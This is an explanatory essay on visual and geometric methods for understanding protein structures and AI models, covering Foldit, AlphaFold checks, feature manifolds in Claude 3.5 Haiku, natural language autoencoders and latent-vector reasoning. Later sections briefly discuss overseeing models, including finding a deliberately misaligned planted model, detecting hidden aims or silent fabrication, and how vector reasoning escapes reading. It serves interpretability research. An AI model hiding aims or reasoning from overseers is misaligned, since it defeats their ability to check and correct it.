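Pauling succeeded because he knew a lot about which shapes the chain could not take. *High-Resolution Crystal Structures of Protein Helices Reconciled with Three-Centered Hydrogen Bonds* lists his constraints. The atoms that link one unit to the next lie in a plane, which others in the field had not appreciated, and the hydrogen bonds that hold the coil together should be as good as possible. He also saw no reason why a turn of the helix should contain a whole number of units. He and his colleagues assumed that every unit has the same shape, so they had to find only two backbone angles instead of 200. The helix they published in 1951 has about 3.6 units per turn.

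The published drawing was a mirror image of the real helix, which Dunitz noticed half a century later (*Pauling's Left-Handed α-Helix*, 2001). Amino acids can exist in two mirror-image forms, and Pauling had arbitrarily drawn the one that natural proteins don't use. Chemists could build either a left-handed or a right-handed helix from the correct form, and neither looked obviously wrong. Within months, Maurice Huggins pointed out that the left-handed helix would put two atoms only 2.64 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The argument continued until 1960, when John Kendrew's team determined the structure of the protein myoglobin from X-ray measurements and found that all its helices were right-handed.

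In the late 1930s, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed an attractive but completely wrong model of proteins, in which the chains link up into closed cages related to the Platonic solids. The cages depended on a chemical link that researchers have since found only in rare cases. Pauling's model, by contrast, relied on bond lengths and angles that his group had studied closely.

### The Ramachandran plot and the folding funnel

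Two of the backbone angles at each amino acid in a protein, φ and ψ, can be plotted on a flat page without losing information. The third is nearly always close to 180° because the link between amino acids is flat. In 1963, G. N. Ramachandran, C. Ramakrishnan and V. Sasisekharan introduced a plot with φ on the horizontal axis and ψ on the vertical, where each amino acid is one point. They treated atoms as hard spheres and calculated which combinations of φ and ψ would make the atoms collide. An amino acid in an alpha helix lies near φ = −57°, ψ = −47°, well inside an allowed region. A point in an empty part of the plot suggests that someone has forced the chain into a strained position.

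The *Ramachandran plot* is faithful because it has one axis for each of the two angles it displays. A reader needs to remember only that opposite edges of the plot meet, because −180° and 180° are the same angle. If the points are numbered, the plot also records the approximate shape of the whole backbone. But nobody can see that shape in the plot, or tell whether two distant parts of the chain collide, because that depends on all the angles between them. Turning a single bond by 1° moves an atom by almost an ångström if the atom is 50 ångströms from the bond's axis.

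The *folding funnel* depicts a bowl-shaped landscape, with unfolded shapes around the rim and the folded protein at the bottom. According to *Utilizing Molecular Dynamics Simulations, Machine Learning, Cryo-EM, and NMR Spectroscopy*, the vertical axis represents free energy and the horizontal axes represent the protein's freedom to change shape. The two horizontal directions thus stand for hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

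The funnel drawing makes protein folding look like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, which hides how greatly partly folded shapes outnumber the folded one. In the example with 200 angles, each angle that becomes correct lowers the energy by 3kT, so the landscape slopes towards the folded shape from everywhere and has no traps. Even so, the chain would usually have about 20 wrong angles and would be completely folded less than a billionth of the time, because only one shape has no wrong angles while about 10³³ have exactly 20. For the chain to be folded even half the time, the complete structure needs an additional energy advantage of about 21kT. The funnel's width is supposed to represent the number of available shapes, but no drawing can show a ratio of 10³³ to scale.

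The image of a bowl also hides the possibility that the route matters. Levinthal described an enzyme that stayed intact up to 90°C once formed, although some mutant versions could form only below 37°C. He concluded that the order of events matters, at least when subunits assemble, and that a protein's final shape need not be the one with the lowest energy. But the slow step for this enzyme was the pairing of two chains, so the example is weak evidence about how a single chain folds.

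The folding funnel illustrates energy landscape theory, which has evidence in its favour. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* explains that biochemists once expected proteins to fold through a series of partly folded stages, then found some that fold in a single all-or-none step. The theory can account for this. *Visualization of Protein Folding Funnels in Lattice Models* adds that the theory has quantitatively explained folding data for several proteins. These are good reasons to accept the theory, but they come from calculations that nobody could read off the bowl-shaped drawing. The drawing is useful for conveying that folding is biased towards one shape, but viewers can't use it to judge how fast a given protein folds or whether it stays folded.

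### What Foldit players achieved

The game Foldit tested whether ordinary people's spatial skills could help find protein structures. David Baker's research group had been running its modelling software, Rosetta, on volunteers' computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that volunteers wrote in to say they could do a better job themselves.

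Foldit players pull and twist a protein on the screen. The game highlights atoms that are too close together, empty spaces inside the protein, and water-repelling parts that stick out into the water. Rosetta calculates the energy of each shape, and a lower energy earns a higher score. Players can also have Rosetta make small adjustments. Koepnick and Haydon explain that players don't need to know the molecular details because these are built into the game.

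*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and Treuille, 2010) compared players with an automatic Rosetta method on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. More than 57,000 players contributed to the project. Players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. Rosetta's models were closer to the true structures on the other two, but still basically wrong.

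One of the ten puzzles required players to swap two neighbouring strands. They had to pull much of the structure apart, which made their score worse before it improved. About 8% of them made the swap. The players' top-scoring model differed from the true structure by 1.4 ångströms, averaged over the backbone, compared with 4.5 for the software's. The software had tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because of their high energy. Players were less successful when they had to start from a fully stretched-out chain.

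*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) describes how players of the protein-folding game Foldit helped to find the structure of an enzyme that specialists had failed to solve for over a decade. The players had three weeks to model the enzyme, which has 114 amino acids and comes from a virus that causes AIDS in monkeys. Crystallographers already had X-ray data but needed an approximately correct model to interpret them. One player improved the strands of a rough model, a teammate improved the core, and another tucked in a loop. A program then compared the top-scoring models with the X-ray data and identified this one as a likely solution. Within hours, further refinement showed that it was almost certainly correct.

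Khatib and colleagues also report where players failed. In a prediction contest, players often began with models that Rosetta had already optimised. Almost any change lowered their score, so they stayed close to a wrong structure. However, they recognised one nearly correct model that the software had ranked fourth out of five, and improved it into the best entry for that protein.

In a later contest, people fitted a protein into a map of electron density, a three-dimensional cloud, calculated from X-ray data, that shows where the atoms are. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) compared 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. A team of players produced the best model, with the fewest atomic clashes and a slightly better fit to the data than the best crystallographer's.

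The players' spatial skill only partly explains this result. The game had made them model parts of the protein that were too disordered to see, and the researchers removed these parts by copying the top crystallographer's choice of what to leave out. Horowitz and colleagues also credit Rosetta's energy calculation, which covers more of the physics than the crystallographers' program did. In early trials, players ignored the density map until how well their model fit it counted towards their score.

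### Designs that looked right

In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) asked Foldit players to design entirely new proteins. Players had seven days to fold a stretched-out chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and choose its sequence. The first top-scoring designs were long helices without a core. They had very low energy, but nothing in them favored one folded shape over the others. The researchers added rules that rewarded compact proteins, then had bacteria produce 12 of the new designs. Six folded as intended, as far as the tests could show.

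The best designs so far were all bundles of helices, so the researchers limited how much of a protein could be helical. Players then combined helices with flat sheets in designs that looked just like experts' work, but only 4 of the 37 that the researchers tested folded properly. Many amino acids in the designs were in unfavourable regions of the Ramachandran plot, which meant that the backbone was strained.

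Rosetta had given these designs good scores because it underestimated the energy of such strain. Experts hadn't noticed this error because they usually built backbones from pieces of natural proteins, which are rarely strained. The researchers corrected the energy calculation, limited the shapes of loops and gave players an interactive Ramachandran plot. Of the next 97 designs tested, 46 folded properly. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody knows how much the plot contributed. Still, the plot had exposed an error that even professional protein designers couldn't see in the three-dimensional model.

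Of the 146 designs, 56 succeeded, and these came from 36 players. They included 20 kinds of fold, one of which was unknown in nature. The researchers determined four of the structures in detail, and all four closely matched the players' models.

Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave players 58 poor-quality structures to repair from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. An automatic refinement program produced better overall quality scores in 43 cases when it started from the players' versions instead of the originals. The fit to the X-ray data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. The quality score penalises clashes and strained angles, much as the game does, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate structure. Some of the winning players used only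 scripts and automatic tools.

### Checking structures predicted by AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Biologists check its predictions with programs such as MolProbity, which look for atoms that are too close together and for strained backbone angles. They also use AlphaFold's own confidence score, pLDDT, which rates each amino acid from 0 to 100. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* describes scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores of at least 70 as moderate to high.

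The pLDDT score estimates local accuracy, so a predicted structure can score well throughout, and look normal, even if two correctly folded parts are at the wrong angle to each other. The *predicted aligned error* estimates, for each pair of amino acids, how far one would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up on the other. It is usually displayed as a coloured square, which a person can scan for blocks of high error between parts.

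*Functional and Structural Characterization of the Erythrina fusca Seed Lectin EFusL* used the newer AlphaFold 3 to model a seed protein from a coral tree, and checked the model with confidence measures and four structure-checking programs. These checks can reveal a bad model, but none compares the model with a measurement of the protein itself. Geometry checks also become less informative as predictors improve, because a program that has learned what proteins look like can produce a wrong structure with normal bonds and angles.

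Confidence scores can also fail to show which models fit the experimental data. *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* describes an unidentified protein in the shell of a virus. Researchers had four candidate sequences, and AlphaFold produced a highly confident model for each. All four models may have been good predictions for their own sequences, but only one could be the protein in the shell, and the researchers could identify it only by fitting the models into a density map. In another virus, models of two proteins had fairly poor confidence scores but fitted the map relatively well after minor adjustments.

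Some errors in protein structures are hard to see because of how people draw proteins. The usual ribbon drawing shows the path of the backbone and leaves out most of the atoms. *Seeing the PDB* explains that Jane Richardson, who drew many early ribbons by hand, adjusted them to compensate for optical illusions until they looked right. A ribbon can look right even if the sequence has slipped by one position along part of it, which puts the wrong amino acid at every point in that stretch. Petrides and colleagues found a slip of this kind in a published structure of a yeast protein. It had moved one amino acid by 3.2 ångströms. That amino acid is probably important, because it is the same in all 1,522 related sequences they compared.

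Experiments provide much stronger evidence. In a test that *AlphaFold two years on* summarises, Terwilliger and colleagues took 215 recent crystal structures that had required additional experiments to solve, probably because no existing model was close enough. AlphaFold's predictions were close enough to solve 208 of them. The predictions are therefore usually very good, but a biologist still needs data on a particular protein to know whether its prediction is one of the exceptions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares predictions with 102 density maps calculated without using the published structures. This matters because a map calculated with the help of a structure can look more like that structure than the data justify.

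The same combination of picture and data helped Foldit players. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that players could not get close to the correct fold of one protein with only computer-generated models, but reached it when they also had a density map from an electron microscope.

### Features inside protein models

Biologists also study what AI models have learned from protein sequences. A *protein language model* learns to predict missing amino acids, much as a text model predicts words. Its activations don't resemble a molecule, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to split them into features. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* does this for ESM2, a model with 650 million parameters, to look for short sequence patterns that affect what a protein does. Its autoencoder represents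 each list of 1,280 activation values using a dictionary of 40,960 features.

Biologists can test such features in ways that are often unavailable for text. If a feature seems to mark the part of an enzyme that binds a metal, they can check it against enzymes whose binding sites are already known. They can also change the amino acids it marks and measure whether the enzyme still works. Neither test requires picturing the 1,280-dimensional space.

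The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA rather than proteins, found a feature that seemed to respond to *prophages*, virus genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA* tested it on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active at the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average score for locating prophages was 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier that used Evo 2 without the autoencoder. The label is therefore partly right, but a biologist who had seen only the clean examples would trust the feature too much.

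A feature may also reflect something researchers put into the model themselves. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The researchers trained the model on measurements of how much heat nanobodies can withstand, then trained an autoencoder on its activations. They point out that the features are therefore not independent of those measurements. If a feature matches heat stability, biologists still need to test it on nanobodies the model wasn't trained on.

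## Working systems: geometric pictures of what language models compute

Researchers have traced a few computations inside language models to feature manifolds, the curves and surfaces in activation space along which a quantity such as a count or a date varies. A feature manifold may take up only two, three or six of an activation's thousands of dimensions, so a person can look at much of it. The most thoroughly tested example comes from the task of deciding where to start a new line of text.

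### Counting characters along a curve

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends, although its input tokens don't indicate how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this.

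In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, lines can have up to 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", and the line would reach only 46 characters. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word.

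To find out whether the activations contain the character count, the researchers fitted a *linear probe*, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. In an early layer, the probe reached an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. This result is consistent with the model storing the count along a straight line, like the marks on a ruler.

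A semicircle would give the same result. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 are evenly spaced around a semicircle, and a probe predicts each count from its horizontal coordinate. The R² is 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, although no part of the semicircle is straight. The coordinate changes too slowly near the two ends, but the resulting errors are small compared with the range of counts.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for each count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional because the count alone specifies a position on it.

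In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) displayed six dimensions as 15 flat panels, one for each pair of dimensions. Viewers have to combine the panels themselves, since nobody can see all six dimensions at once. The researchers also found that the activation vector for the first token of a text can be far longer than the rest, and a few such outliers can hide the pattern among the other points in a plot.

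Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder. Ten of the features respond to the character count, each within a limited range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ten features' directions mark ten places along the curve. Combining the two or three features active at any count closely reproduces the rest of the curve, with slight kinks.

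### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar activations. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine between their activations falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this pattern as a side effect of squeezing the curve of activations into few dimensions, but someone who saw it might look for something that distant counts have in common.

With 150 dimensions, a model could make each count similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. With only a few, it has to approximate this. For a simple example, suppose the counts lie around a circle, and the one at angle θ has the five coordinates

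(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5.

The cosine between two counts that are an angle Δ apart is then (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 104°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Counts on opposite sides of the circle are slightly similar, although they are unrelated. Such a curve appears to ripple when drawn in three dimensions.

The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern of similarities, so the ripples don't depend on anything specific to text.

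### Turning one curve to meet another

The model represents line widths on a separate curve and stores them at the tokens that start new lines. It compares the current count with the width using *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention head transforms the activations of both tokens and takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head draws on the earlier token.

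Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for every width. Suppose both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2°, and the head turns the counts by 10°. A width of 50 is at 100°. A count of 45 moves from 90° to 100°, so the two match exactly and the dot product is 1. A count of 20 moves from 40° to 50°, so its dot product is cos 50°, or 0.64. With the five coordinates above, that dot product would be only 0.39, so the additional waves that cause the ripples also make the match more precise.

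This would not work if counts and widths lay along straight lines, because the dot product would be proportional to the count times the width. For a width of 50, it would keep growing as the line of text got longer, instead of peaking near the end. A straight line also makes it hard to tell neighbouring counts apart unless large counts are represented by enormous numbers.

The first head examined gives similar results when 5 and when 17 characters remain, so one head is not enough to distinguish all the relevant distances. Other heads in the same layer turn the curve by different amounts, and together the heads distinguish them all. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one place where the text has a line break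 and one where it doesn't, a three-dimensional version of this boundary ranks the first higher 91% of the time.

### Testing the picture

These drawings don't show whether the model uses the curve, so the researchers tested this by removing the subspace that contains it from an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Then they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for the true count, 42, and adding the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

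The third test was a kind of visual illusion. Some of the heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", which programming tools use in lists of code changes, where the count may have to start somewhere other than the beginning of the line. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths, the heads drew partly on "@@" instead of the previous line break. This disrupted the prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 79% before the insertion.

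They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line usually remained the most likely continuation. A few pairs, mostly from programming, severely disrupted the prediction, and these tended to be the pairs that distracted the heads most. This is strong evidence for the account of the mechanism, because the account led the researchers to an error they would have been unlikely to find by trying random texts. An overseer would also want to know about this kind of error.

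The account is incomplete. The researchers did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. They also relied on features alone for the parts of the computation that concern word meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues' first attempt, which used probes and interventions but no dictionary of features, went badly. They did not know that they had to distinguish the count from the line width, or that the width would appear only at line breaks. The features helped, but reading the texts that activated them did not show how dozens of similar features differed, a problem that also arose in the tests of single features. Running the model on artificial texts with known line widths worked. They say that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and suits known quantities such as counts much better than complex concepts.

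### Circles, a sphere and beliefs

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. When they moved an activation around the circle, the model's output changed as they predicted. A model asked which day comes five days after Friday, for instance, could find the answer by moving five sevenths of the way around the circle, from Friday to Wednesday.

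Language models may represent stars and constellations as points on a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", with 188 objects in place of X. They reduced the activations to eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to positions on the celestial sphere. They tested the map by leaving out each object in turn and predicting its position. In six of the models, the median error at the best layers was between 12° and 21°, compared with 90° for random guessing. A circle with a radius of 12° covers about 1% of the sky.

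Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign that the models had stored a flat star chart. A flat chart has to be cut somewhere, which puts neighbouring stars on either side of the cut at opposite edges, and the researchers found no such jump in position. They also found no consistent relation between the models' representations and how far away the stars are, which rules out an ordinary three-dimensional map of space.

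The sphere's role in the models is unclear. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly on this test, but when asked directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, so the accurate coordinates must come from somewhere else. The sphere also nearly vanished from the leading components when the sentences concerned a star's age or temperature instead of its neighbours. A person can view the sphere from every side without distortion and still not know what the model uses it for.

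In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the model had to infer. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution a belief. The model's activations traced one curve as the researchers varied the mean and another as they varied the spread.

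They then tried to change the belief. A common method is to move the activation along a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 to the average for a mean of 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions should centre on 500 with the same spread as before. They did centre on 500, but they were spread far too widely. Moving along the curve largely avoided this problem.

The straight line between the two ends of the semicircle passes through the centre of the circle, which is as far from the arc's midpoint as from its ends. A linear probe can read a position on the semicircle almost perfectly, but moving an activation in the probe's direction takes it off the curve. An overseer who corrects a model's belief this way may change something else without noticing.

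### Where the shapes come from

Many of these shapes may reflect how often words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved this for word embeddings, simple models that learn only from pairs of words.

1. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

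2. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a 12 × 12 table of these values, each row is then the row above it, shifted by one place.

3. Applied to a wave that repeats once a year, such a table only makes the wave larger or smaller. The same is true of waves that repeat twice a year, three times a year, and so on, so these waves are the months' coordinates along the principal components.

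4. If months occur together less often the further apart they are, the slowest waves are the largest. The first two components are then a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, which together make a circle. The faster waves add ripples.

Years don't repeat, so they lie on an open curve instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues' formulas for both cases closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They also closely match the activations of large language models, although the proof doesn't cover those. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues obtained a circle of months in another simple model, which compresses lists of 10,000 common words into 1,000 numbers (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026). The overlap between directions is useful in this model because the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas".

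When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so they contain enough information to put the months in order.

This theory makes it less likely that researchers are only imagining the circles, but if the statistics of language are enough to produce a circle, its presence doesn't show that a model reasons with it. The title of a study by Feucht and colleagues, which Karkada and colleagues cite, says that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The open curves need even more caution, because when the similarity between years falls off slowly, the formula gives the same waves, in the same proportions, as PCA of a random walk.

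### Do people find only the shapes they recognise?

Engels and colleagues relied heavily on visual inspection to find circular features. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, plotted the results with PCA, and looked through thousands of these plots. Of about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, only those for the days of the week and the months clearly stood out.

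Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers find what is easiest to see. A circle fits in two dimensions, so it is easy to see in a plot. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on clock-like arithmetic, so they were primed to notice more. They might have missed equally important shapes because those shapes need more dimensions or look unfamiliar.

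A plot can also make an unfamiliar shape look familiar. The points (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), where a and b are any two angles, form a surface in four dimensions, and each point records two independent quantities. A plot of the first two coordinates shows a circle, with no sign of b.

The objection is a good one about what people miss, but the circles have passed tests that don't rely on visual judgment, including interventions and a mathematical prediction. The objection does undermine any claim that models mostly use simple shapes, because the plots were a biased sample.

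### Comparing shapes by how well they fit

One way to rely less on people's eyes is to score several shapes on the same data. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each candidate shape by the distances it implies. If the dates of a year lie on a line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible. If they lie on a circle, those dates are neighbours. For each candidate, a program looks for the linear projection W of the activations x whose distances come closest to the implied distances d. It then calculates the *stress* on activations that it did not use for the fit:

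S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

The sums run over all pairs, and a stress of 0 means a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on questions about time. Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line on a logarithmic scale. The best shape also depended on the question. When the question changed from who was born first to who was born in spring, the dates formed separate clusters.

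Two checks support the method. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the fit became much worse, so the program can't fit just any data to any shape. When they added noise to the subspace the program had found, the model answered fewer questions correctly, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

However, several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and the researchers needed hundreds of resampled comparisons to separate them. They suggest that a model may represent the same quantity in several shapes at once. The method also tests only the shapes that people propose, so it would not have found the four-dimensional surface above unless someone had thought of it.

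For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe their sky manifold as the first curved feature manifold that has more than one intrinsic dimension and doesn't break down into simpler manifolds, but this earlier result for cities at least comes close to meeting those criteria.

### Looking for shapes among the features

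Another approach is to have a program search for groups of features that belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two clean ways a sparse autoencoder could represent a curve. A small, fixed group of features could cover the whole curve, with their strengths changing along it, or each feature could cover one stretch, as the character-count features do.

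They tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found a messy mixture, which they call *dilution*. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than it had dimensions, and the features partly duplicated one another. Among the features that represented calendar years, some indicated the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. Someone studying one of these features alone could give it a reasonable label without suspecting that it was part of a timeline.

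Dilution is not inevitable. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve of character counts in much the same way. In theory, though, a larger dictionary could use up its capacity dividing a single curve ever more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in a mathematical model that sparse autoencoders may then learn far fewer of the data's features than they have capacity for.

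Bhalla and colleagues looked for the groups by recording which features were active at the same time and fitting a model from physics to these records. The model gives each pair of features a positive number if they tend to be active together and a negative number if they tend to exclude each other. These numbers allow for how common each feature is and for the influence of the other features. Two features with a strongly positive or strongly negative number probably belong to the same shape. In a test with colours, days and temperatures, this method separated the three groups clearly, while comparing the directions of the features, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not.

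Without any labels, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This partly answers the streetlight objection, since a program chose the group. But a person still had to interpret the result, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because it works poorly on features that respond to several things.

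### Putting activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to describe an activation in English instead of drawing it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description, and the reconstructor produces an activation ĥ from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

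*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts natural language autoencoders, whose code is already in English, with sparse autoencoders, where someone has to label the features after training. The usual measure of success is the share of variation among activations that the reconstructions capture.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If the verbalizer wrote about cheese whenever a text concerned the law, the reconstructor could learn this code and reconstruct the activations just as accurately. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar experiment. Training normally starts from another model's guesses about what an activation might mean. When the experimenters replaced these guesses with implausible statements, the trained system reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as usual, but 99.3% of its statements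 were implausible.

Researchers therefore need other checks, such as comparing what a description says about the input text with the text itself. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that some of these claims are verifiably false, and that longer training doesn't make false claims less frequent. This check can't verify the claims that matter most for oversight, such as whether a model has a hidden aim.

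Researchers test these descriptions by planting something in a model for the tool to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a deliberately misaligned model, and AI agents with access to the descriptions investigated it better than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added tests of whether the descriptions reveal knowledge that a model has not expressed, show that a hint has misled it, or expose something it has silently made up. Using activations from several layers and tokens reduced false claims and improved the results. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell again with longer training.

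*Activation oracles* answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model on questions whose answers they already knew from the text that produced the activation, which makes the answers easy to score. But an overseer would mostly want to ask questions that the text doesn't answer, and a model that scores well on questions with known answers may not do as well on these.

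Both tools replace a spatial problem with a reading problem, which suits people much better. Berdnikov and Liokumovich point out a drawback, which is that the tools are themselves opaque. A person can rotate a curve, measure it and move an activation along it, but to check a description in English they have to trust a second neural network or find a separate way to test what it wrote.

### Reasoning in vectors

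Most language models that reason step by step write the steps down, so a person can at least read them. Some experimental models instead feed an activation straight back in as the next input. Meta researchers introduced a well-known example, Coconut, in 2024. In tests with the small model GPT-2, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required planning, but worse on school mathematics problems.

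An activation can hold far more information than a token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most 17 bits. One of the model's activations has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Much of that may be noise or repetition, but the activation still has plenty of room for content that a written step would omit.

Coconut's developers investigated the vectors by making the model switch back to words partway through and comparing the probabilities of the possible next steps. They concluded that one vector could represent several options at once, whereas a written step usually contains only one. This check works only if the model's words after the switch reflect what the vectors contained.

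Researchers can apply probes, shape-fitting and verbal descriptions to such vectors, but they developed these methods mainly on models that reason in text. With those models, they can use the surrounding words to label data for a probe and to catch false descriptions. A long chain of vectors has no text between the question and the answer, so an overseer would have to rely on interventions, planted test cases, or checking the final answer without following the reasoning.

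## Working systems: machine-checked proofs and certificates

In mathematics, people can often check an AI system's answer without following its reasoning. The simplest way is to ask for a *certificate*, an object that may be hard to find but lets anyone verify a claim by routine computation. For example, multiplying the factors 83 and 97 verifies that 8,051 is not prime. Certificates work just as well for arrangements in 11 dimensions, because the computation doesn't require anyone to picture them.

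### How many balls can touch one

The *kissing number* of a space is the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of that size without overlapping. In the plane it is 6, the number of coins that fit around another coin of the same size. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether it is 12 or 13 in three dimensions. Twelve balls leave so much spare room that nobody can tell by looking whether a thirteenth would fit. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians needed more than two centuries to prove that the number is 12. They know the exact number only for 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 dimensions.

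A person can check a proposed arrangement using only the coordinates of the outer balls' centres, with the middle ball at the origin. The centres must all be equally far from the origin, and no two may be closer to each other than they are to the origin.

In four dimensions, 24 points have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to 0, such as (1, −1, 0, 0). Each is √2 from the origin. The squared distance between two of them is 4 minus twice their dot product. The dot product of two different points is at most 1, so they are at least √2 apart. This proves that 24 balls can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), Oleg Musin proved that 24 is the maximum and first announced the proof in 2004.

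The same recipe gives 220 balls in 11 dimensions, but much better arrangements exist. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, recount how the record rose. Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found one of 593. AI agents then reached 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where they build on one another's submissions. Checking all 182,106 pairs of balls in an arrangement of 604 takes about two million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

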